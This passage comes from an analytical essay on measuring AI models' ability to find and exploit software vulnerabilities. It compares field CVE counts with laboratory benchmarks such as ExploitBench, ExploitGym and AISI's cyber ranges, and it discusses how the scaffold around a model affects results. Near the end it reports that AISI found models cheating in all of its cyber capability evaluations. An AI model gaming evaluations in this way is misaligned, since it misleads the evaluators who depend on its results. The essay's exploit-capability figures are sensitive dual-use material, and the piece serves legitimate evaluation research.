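| Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 (OSS-Fuzz) | 250–275 | 595 | 2.2–2.4 |
| Different bugs exploited (Firefox test) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
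| Trials with at least partial control (Firefox test) | 15.2% | 84.0% | 5.5 |
| Trials with a full exploit (Firefox test) | 0.8% | 72.4% | about 90 |
| Crashes at tier 5 (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 10 | undefined |

(The 90% in the second row applies the 42% reduction in misses to Opus 4.6's miss rate of 18%, which assumes that XBOW used the same cases for both figures.)

The ratio of the new model's results to the old model's runs from slightly below one to about 90, depending mostly on which outcome is counted. This is partly because the old model's score limits how large the ratio can be. Opus 4.6 already found 82% of XBOW's known vulnerabilities, so no model could have improved on it by more than a factor of about 1.2. It almost never completed a Firefox exploit, so the ratio there could be very large.

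When a difficult task has several steps, a moderate improvement at each step can also produce a much larger improvement on the whole task. As an invented example, suppose that an exploit takes five steps in a row, and that a new model raises the chance of getting each step right from 38% to 94%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 0.8% to about 73%, which is a more than 90-fold increase from a roughly 2.5-fold improvement at each step.

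Real models probably don't improve evenly across the steps. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that Opus 4.8 often gained partial control in the Firefox test but rarely managed the last part of the task, turning that control into a full exploit.

The most relevant results for finding and fixing bugs are therefore the lower rows of the crash ladder and XBOW's miss rates, which show a real but fairly modest gain. The ninetyfold figure is not a forecast of how many more bugs a pipeline will find.

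Anthropic has continued to run both tests. For the 2026 system cards, it cut the OSS-Fuzz set to about 830 entry points with known crashing inputs. Mythos Preview caused a crash on 76.7% of these, compared with roughly 9% of the original 7,000, so changing the targets can affect a model's score far more than changing the model does. The table combines results from the June card and the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5 results are the same in both.

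| Model | Any crash (OSS-Fuzz) | Top grade (OSS-Fuzz) | Full exploit (Firefox test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Mythos Preview's Firefox result changed little, from 72.4% in April to 70.8% in June, which suggests the test is fairly repeatable. The models also rank differently depending on the column. Opus 5 causes crashes slightly more often than Mythos Preview but completes fewer exploits.

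Mythos 5.1, however, failed only five of 250 trials on the Firefox test, so the test can no longer show much improvement. Mozilla has also patched the bugs, so later models may have seen the fixes in training. Keeping the same targets made the models easier to compare, but it brought back the score ceiling and the risk of memorisation that had led Anthropic to search for unknown flaws.

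## The case that field counts mostly measure spending and attention

Organisations published far more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in 2025, and sceptics doubt that a better model is the main reason. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits for searching their software. The money and publicity came in the same weeks as the model. The same organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much searching with an older model.

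### Epoch AI's 21 organisations

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model's hacking abilities. It counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs that 21 prominent organisations published each month. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. Epoch AI warns that earlier models might have found these flaws too, and that the spike may reflect a sharp rise in spending, although it grants that the spike looks like conclusive evidence of the model's abilities.

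The $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches the size of Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000. OpenAI opened a similar programme for defenders in May, which added to the total.

It's also unclear how many of the 21 organisations used Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's June article describes them as companies that used the model through Project Glasswing, but the selection rule on Epoch AI's data page, *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), doesn't mention model access. An organisation qualifies if it makes widely used software or hardware, or runs a major open-source project, and has published at least 50 CVEs since 2020. Seventeen are vendors such as Microsoft and Apple, and the other four are Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. Splitting the 21 by early access would create a rough control group, but Epoch AI doesn't do this.

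The series also dates each flaw by when the organisation published it, not when someone found it, and it doesn't include how much anyone spent on searching. Reporting rules can change the counts too. Linux began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and soon issued them for thousands of bug fixes, which raised its counts in 2024 and 2025 without anyone getting better at finding flaws.

Epoch AI also publishes monthly totals for every organisation that assigns CVEs. Those totals give the percentages in the middle column below.

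| Month of 2026 | All organisations, high and critical CVEs compared with the 2025 average | The 21 organisations, compared with their 2025 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17% above | not given |
| March | 79% above | not given |
| April | 57% above | 142% above |
| May | 99% above | 262% above |

The overall count was higher in March than in April, although Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April 7. Epoch AI points out that some people were searching with the model before the announcement, which may explain part of the March figure. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* counts CVEs from twenty large vendors and finds that the rise was already under way in February.

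CVE counts also rose more at the prominent organisations than elsewhere. According to a later update from Epoch AI, the 21 published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, about five times their highest monthly total before the announcement. Everyone else published roughly 2,900, at most two and a half times as many as in July 2025. The prominent organisations probably had better access to new models, but they also had more money and security staff, so either could explain the gap. Epoch AI thinks flaws have almost certainly become easier to find, and that greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed to the rise.

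Spending can't explain everything, since Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test with the same number of runs. But that test doesn't measure how much of the rise in published CVEs came from the model.

### One vulnerability in curl

The sceptics' most concrete example is curl, a data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, a scan of curl's code using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up but never received access, so someone with access scanned about 178,000 lines of the code and sent him the report.

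The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity. Epoch AI calls the other four false positives, but Stenberg counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. The three false positives described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers. Stenberg's count is better because his team assessed the findings.

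The report also contained about twenty ordinary bugs, and hardly any of those were false, so Epoch AI can cite curl as evidence of few false positives even though four of the five claimed vulnerabilities turned out not to be vulnerabilities. The model could find real bugs but often misjudged which ones were security problems.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the setup was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools. Those tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

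The low count could mean that Mythos Preview adds little to what those tools could already do, or that they had left so few bugs that even a far better model would have found almost nothing. Stenberg himself notes that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that curl is only one codebase.

Later releases suggest that curl still had vulnerabilities to find. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* reports that the June release fixed 18 CVEs. The October release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, as Stenberg recounts in the posts leading up to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. One was a high-severity memory flaw, only the third high-severity flaw that curl had published since 2021. An Anthropic researcher found it in September with OSS Scanner, the company's service for searching open-source projects. The May scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities,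 so it missed this flaw unless someone introduced it over the summer.

That still doesn't show that Mythos Preview is weak. Stenberg doesn't know what the scan cost, and the report mentions agents that read files and checked each candidate against the source code. Anthropic's own pipeline also runs the program on test cases. If the curl scan relied on reading alone, it was less thorough than the searches behind Anthropic's best-known results.

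More people were also searching curl by then. AISLE (2026) writes that Stenberg's post about how little Mythos Preview had found "unleashed a wave of research" on the project. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), also from May, puts the rate of security reports at double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. So the count in curl rose partly because of attention, as the sceptics would expect.

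Anthropic's November scan produced 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with May's.

### Small models and the missing search

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested the sceptics' claim more directly. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased at the launch. Each model got one request and no tools.

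All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Their results differed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. One model worked out the whole problem, another got part of it, and one classified the code as robust. If cheap models can recognise such flaws, perhaps organisations could have found them before April by paying for a broad enough search.

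But a model that calls everything vulnerable would pass this test too. After a reader raised the problem, Fort ran six of the models three times each on the flawed FreeBSD function and on the repaired version. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

Fort also gave the models the function that contained the flaw, so they did not have to search for it. The OpenBSD prompt even specified which kind of arithmetic problem to consider. He acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

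Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this help matters. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw, with no hints, and ran each model eight times. Only two of the 40 runs on the FreeBSD file, both by GPT-5.4, named the right function and part of the mechanism as their main finding. When Semgrep supplied just the function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each succeeded in all eight runs. Given the whole OpenBSD file, the models named the right function as their main finding in one run out of 40.

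This is good evidence that Fort's test was much easier than a real search, but weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws. Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had used about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, not eight. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of a hundred has a 92% chance of missing it in all eight.

For *System Over Model*, Fort then tried a full search, running GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on about 35,000 files from FreeBSD's kernel. The scan took ten hours, and the API bill for all his experiments that weekend was under $100. Automatic filtering left hundreds of candidate bugs, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was still assessing another that was about 26 years old.

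Fort also had six models scan the file with the showcased FreeBSD flaw, this time in a scaffold that filtered their findings. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. This was much better than the bare models' result, and it supports his argument that the system around a model matters a great deal. He reports no similar success with the OpenBSD flaw, and some of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier were missed by all the models. Cheap models with a good scaffold can find real flaws, but nobody has shown that they could have found most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

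AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells a system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the choice of model. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort compares AISLE and Anthropic by their credited CVEs. He counts three for each company in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE to one for Anthropic in an April release of OpenSSL. He doesn't give either company's spending or number of runs. These are also field counts, so the sceptics' objection to Anthropic's numbers applies to them.

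Cloudflare has evidence that avoids some of these problems, because it ran several models in the same scaffold. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other frontier models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" as Mythos Preview. This overlap is more striking because Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to adapt the scaffold to that model's strengths, which probably favoured it in the comparison. But Cloudflare doesn't say how large a "fair number" is, and the case for spending over capability is stronger if it means nearly all of the bugs than if it means a third.

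### Schneier's objection

Much of this argument continues because Anthropic hasn't published the data that could settle it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says there is "something fishy" about the programme's figures because Anthropic reports many vulnerabilities but almost no patches. He considers it a big problem that the company refuses to release details and expects people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

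The complaint about disclosure is fair, since readers can learn little about the model from a total alone. The low number of patches is less suspicious than Schneier suggests, because maintainers can fall far behind when reports arrive quickly, as Stenberg's account of curl shows.

Schneier's claim that the model is no better goes too far, though. Missing data that prevent us from confirming Anthropic's claim also prevent us from ruling it out, and XBOW's tests on known web vulnerabilities did find an improvement over Opus 4.6. Schneier also may not be neutral. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay reviewing the sceptics' arguments, he appears to be an adviser to AISLE and relied mainly on its research when he called the model marketing hype.

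### Where the sceptics credit the model

The dispute is mostly about finding flaws. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear and large advance at exploiting them, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on its index of cyber benchmarks. Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and he thinks the model is almost certainly much more powerful in general. Cloudflare found that other models often identified an interesting bug and explained why it mattered, but stopped before proving that an attacker could use it.

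Epoch AI also credits Mythos Preview with fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, although curl's maintainers would probably dispute the claim about severity. It suspects that false positives fell partly because of the model's skill at exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare also reports fewer vague findings and clearer steps for reproducing flaws, so its staff could decide with less work whether to fix or dismiss each finding.

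## The case for laboratory tests with a fixed scaffold

Sceptics object to field counts because money and attention changed in the same weeks as the model. In a laboratory test, the tester controls both. The tester can give two models the same tasks, scaffold and budget, and no maintainer fixes any of the targets between runs.

In a laboratory test, the tester also knows which flaws the code contains. In the field, the total number of flaws, D, is unknown, so the miss rate can't be calculated from the flaws a pipeline finds. A search that reports 100 true flaws missed half of them if the code held 200, and 99% if it held 10,000. More review doesn't settle which, because reviewers see only what the model reported.

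If a model solves k of N known tasks, its miss rate is (N − k) / N, and the tester can calculate the uncertainty in that rate. For example, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 41 bugs in the ExploitBench benchmark, or 44%. If those bugs were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 59%. That interval is wide, but nobody can calculate one for the share of Firefox's flaws that the model found, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

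### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its "narrow" suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, and only eight of those are at expert level. Each model gets five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

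AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed people on over a third of the tasks. It can then calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

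The 2.5-million-token limit understates what the models can do, but AISI keeps it, along with a simple scaffold, so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. AISI also ran the two harder levels with 50 million tokens, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks that way, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert task.

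AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
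| Mythos Preview, later version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The ranges have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether this model could attack a well-defended network.

Because the tests stay the same, AISI can compare models that different companies released months apart. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6 from February. A company that had switched its pipeline from one to the other would have struggled to establish that. The same number of tokens can still cost different amounts, since a 100-million-token run cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an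 estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far a model can get in exploiting a known bug. It uses 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with its normal defences switched on. Every model gets the same prompt, the same six tools, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. A program, rather than an AI judge, grades 16 capabilities arranged in five ascending tiers.

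The table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached a given tier in at least one of three runs.

| Tier reached | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Gained access beyond that sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 18 |

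Scoring by tier is useful because a pass-or-fail test of the top tier would have scored both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at zero. A test that stopped at triggering the bug would have hidden most of Mythos Preview's lead. GPT-5.5 reached the top tier on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, but this barely narrows that lead.

Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They argue that a limit on money would penalise models with expensive tokens, and a limit on time would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. Their data support the point about time, since models that took similar numbers of turns differed more than tenfold in the hours they took.

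But turns aren't a fair unit of comparison either. The amount of text per turn varied about threefold between models, and XBOW had already seen GPT-5 put long sequences of commands into one step. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average and a GPT-5.5 run $51, so four GPT-5.5 runs were possible for the price of one Mythos Preview run, though the extra runs probably wouldn't have closed a gap of 18 to 0.

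### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software, with 520 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has one two-hour attempt to retrieve a flag by running code it shouldn't be able to run. An AI judge then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

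This is a less controlled comparison than ExploitBench because each model runs in a scaffold that suits it, usually its developer's own. Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models.

| Rule for success | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the flag by any route | 36 | 210 | 226 |
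| Retrieved it using the intended flaw | 15 | 120 | 157 |
| Did so again with standard defences on | 0 | 21 | 45 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is 8% under the first rule, 31% under the second and more than twofold under the third, so the rule for what counts matters as much in a laboratory as in the field. In the laboratory, though, Wang and colleagues applied each rule to every model and published all the results, so readers can choose the rule that fits their question.

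Giving models the same list of tasks also shows which flaws each one missed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 91 flaws in common. Mythos Preview alone exploited another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone exploited 29. An organisation that replaced GPT-5.5 with the stronger Mythos Preview would therefore gain some exploits but lose others, at least with one attempt per flaw.

Some of the scores reflect persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw impossible to exploit. When they allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding on more tasks after two hours. The measured gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview therefore grows with the time limit.

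### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index merges about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's tests, into one scale. It adapts the method of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the published scores. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, but the overlaps are enough to place them all on one scale.

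The formula also shows why a nearly solved benchmark is a poor measure of further capability gains. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, the gain from 95% to 98% is about one task.

The highest achievable score on some benchmarks is below 100% because some of their tasks are defective or impossible. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, have descriptions that are too vague, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. For ExploitGym it uses 65%, because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all ExploitGym tasks, which is about 27% of the possible ones by this estimate.

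On the merged scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This means that a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived about 7 months later if progress had stayed on that trend. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is quite uncertain.

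The index is also less controlled than the tests it combines. Some of its scores come from single attempts and others from the best of 8 or 16, and many come from the companies that built the models. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws, so the index can't settle the sceptics' question about how well they find them.

### How GPT-5.5 seemed to catch up

For a few weeks in spring 2026, public results suggested that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly equal. AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before training and tuning were finished, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 and did better on capture-the-flag tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing.

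AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which raised Mythos Preview's result to 6 of 10. Epoch AI points out that the version released to Glasswing partners in April was much stronger than the early one with the same name. People who called the models equal were therefore right about the early version, which those partners weren't using.

Tests also hid the gap when both models scored near the maximum. On the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six and GPT-5.5 in every attempt at five, which left almost no room for one model to outscore the other.

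Ten attempts is also a small sample. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so 6 against 3 is weak evidence by itself. The results on Cooling Tower and ExploitBench are much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead.

### Saturation

Good benchmarks saturate quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company had found the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Epoch AI considers both Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated.

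In a June 2026 comparison reported by CyberMaterial, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for its preview version, which looks like a minor improvement. On ExploitGym, the updated version scored 39.5% and the preview 25.95%, a relative improvement of about 50%.

The usual reply is that researchers can build harder tests, and they have. One of these, ExploitBench, appeared in May 2026, when no public model could reliably get past its third tier. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%. The table combines its results with those from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers.

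| Test | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 70% | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, bugs from June to August 2026 | not given | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 22.0% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code) | 12.5% | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | not given | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (current real systems) | not given | 15% | 38% |

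Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models are not far behind the leading models from the spring. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, from August, developed browser-engine exploits at a rate close to Mythos Preview's.

These scores shouldn't be combined with May's to show a trend, because OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting rather than at a fixed budget. And GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June is higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3%, perhaps because GPT-5.5-Cyber had specialised training or because the test conditions differed.

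### Memorised answers and defective tasks

Calculating a miss rate requires known answers, but a model may have already read them. *SWE-Test* (2026) cites an analysis of InterCode-CTF, an older capture-the-flag benchmark, in which a frontier model's solutions came from memory about 14% of the time.

Testers can respond by using only recent flaws. For one benchmark of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), Cheng and colleagues kept only the 12 exploits reported after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview still succeeded on all 12. OpenAI built its June-to-August version of ExploitBench for the same reason.

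Both OpenAI models scored far lower on the recent bugs than on the old ones. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but the recent bugs may also be harder. OpenAI also describes the recent scores as rates of full code execution, while the original benchmark gives credit for lower tiers too. The gap between the models is more informative than the drop. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.3 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the old bugs and 7 times as high on the recent ones. If Astra's lead had come mainly from remembering more old bugs, it should have shrunk on the recent ones.

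Models can also cheat without relying on memory. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can at least read the transcripts and rerun the task, and Lee and Brumley scan every ExploitBench run for signs of cheating.

Defective tasks need not distort comparisons between models. If a third of the tasks are impossible, both models fail that third and the ratio of their scores stays the same, just as an unknown D cancels out in the field. Defective tasks are misleading near the highest achievable score, where a model may appear to have room to improve when it has already solved every solvable task.

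### Tests for finding flaws

The most serious gap is in tests of finding vulnerabilities in source code, which is the job Mozilla's pipeline does. In June 2026 Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for this task. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model the location of the flaw. The closest benchmark was Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which outsiders can't run.

Several candidates have appeared since. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover public CVEs that AISLE's system found first, so the answers are known, though later models may have seen them in training. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites CyberGym-E2E, a successor to CyberGym for end-to-end work.

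SWE-Test breaks the skill of finding flaws into parts. An agent gets source code and a target point in the program, and must find an input that makes the program reach that point. The result is easy to check, but reaching a piece of code is only part of finding a flaw in it. For example, fuzzers had run the faulty line behind the old FFmpeg flaw more than five million times without detecting it.

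Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closest to field work. The model gets a goal, such as running code on a machine, and must achieve it on current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges require a new vulnerability and others allow a known one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, so the test can still measure further gains.

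Irregular's difficulty ratings are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the ratings were almost useless for predicting that model's success. Irregular had to predict difficulty because nobody has a list of solutions. For the same reason, the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed may include some that no one could solve. Using real systems with unknown flaws avoids memorised answers, but it also prevents Irregular from measuring the true miss rate, which was the main reason to test in a laboratory.

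## Does an unchanged scaffold isolate the model?

Laboratory tests and XBOW's rerun both keep the scaffold, change the model, and attribute the difference in results to the model. The result is valid only for that scaffold, because the same two models can show a larger gain, a smaller gain, or a loss in another. A scaffold that its owners call unchanged has also often changed in ways they didn't notice.

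### Four scores instead of two

Finding out whether the scaffold matters takes two scaffolds as well as two models, which gives four scores.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | b |
| New model | c | d |

The new model gains c − a in the old scaffold and d − b in the new one. The difference between these two gains is called the interaction:

I = (d − b) − (c − a)

If I is zero, the new model adds the same amount in both scaffolds, and a fixed-scaffold comparison in either one is enough. If I isn't zero, the gain from the model depends on the scaffold, so no single number describes it. A fixed-scaffold comparison in the old scaffold gives c − a, which is what an organisation needs if it plans to keep that scaffold. It doesn't measure d, which shows what the new model can do after engineers have rebuilt the scaffold around it.

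An organisation that changes the model and the scaffold together sees only d − a, which mixes three things:

d − a = (c − a) + (b − a) + I

These are the model's gain in the old scaffold, the scaffold's gain with the old model, and the interaction.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It compares rival models rather than two generations, but the arithmetic is the same. The test is a small version of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects.

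| | SWE-Agent scaffold | HAL Generalist scaffold | Scaffold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 points |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| Model gap | 22 points | 22 points | |

The interaction is zero, so the gap between the models is 22 points in both scaffolds. The scaffold affects the score more than the model does here. Someone who compared GPT-5 in SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.5 in HAL Generalist would find GPT-5 ahead by 12 points and choose the weaker model.

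The zero also depends on comparing the scores by subtraction. Sonnet 4.5 solved 1.5 times as many tasks as GPT-5 in the first scaffold and 2.8 times as many in the second. These ratios are far apart, and people usually compare the yields of vulnerability pipelines as ratios. Even in points, the gaps between models don't all match. A third model, o4-mini, had scores nearly 48 points apart in the two scaffolds, so its gap to the other two models can't be the same in both.

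Guo and colleagues collected public results for two generations of one company's model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at the command line.

| | Terminus 2 scaffold | Codex CLI scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |
| Gain | 18.8 points | 13.3 points |

The interaction is −5.5 points. Moving from GPT-5 in Terminus 2 to GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, would raise an organisation's score by 27.7 points. That is 5.5 points less than the sum of the gains from changing only the model (18.8) and only the scaffold (14.4). These figures come from leaderboard entries whose prompts, versions and budgets may differ, so the size of the interaction is approximate.

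### Studies that found large effects

Starace's study of general-assistant tasks is the most carefully planned of these comparisons, because it fixed its predictions before collecting data. It ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark, with three attempts at each. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The model scored 56% in ReAct, a simple loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again, and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

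That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the loop may not explain the whole gap.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7, the strongest model, depended on its scaffold the most.

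*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. It tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and in a fuller one, OpenCode. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, so the gain from upgrading between them looked about three points smaller in OpenCode. That difference is only ten tasks and could be chance. On two benchmarks with more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program from scratch, only the stronger models did consistently better in OpenCode, so the fuller scaffold made an upgrade look larger.

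A new model can even do worse than the old one in the same scaffold. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested agents on scientific research tasks. Most of their specialised agents, including ones for answering questions from papers, analysing data and writing code, did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. The general ReAct agent did much better with GPT-5, scoring almost 25 points higher than with OpenAI's earlier o3 on a test of running code from research projects. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, which would make it less adaptable to other workflows. A team that ran only the specialised coding agent would have concluded that GPT-5 was less capable than earlier models.

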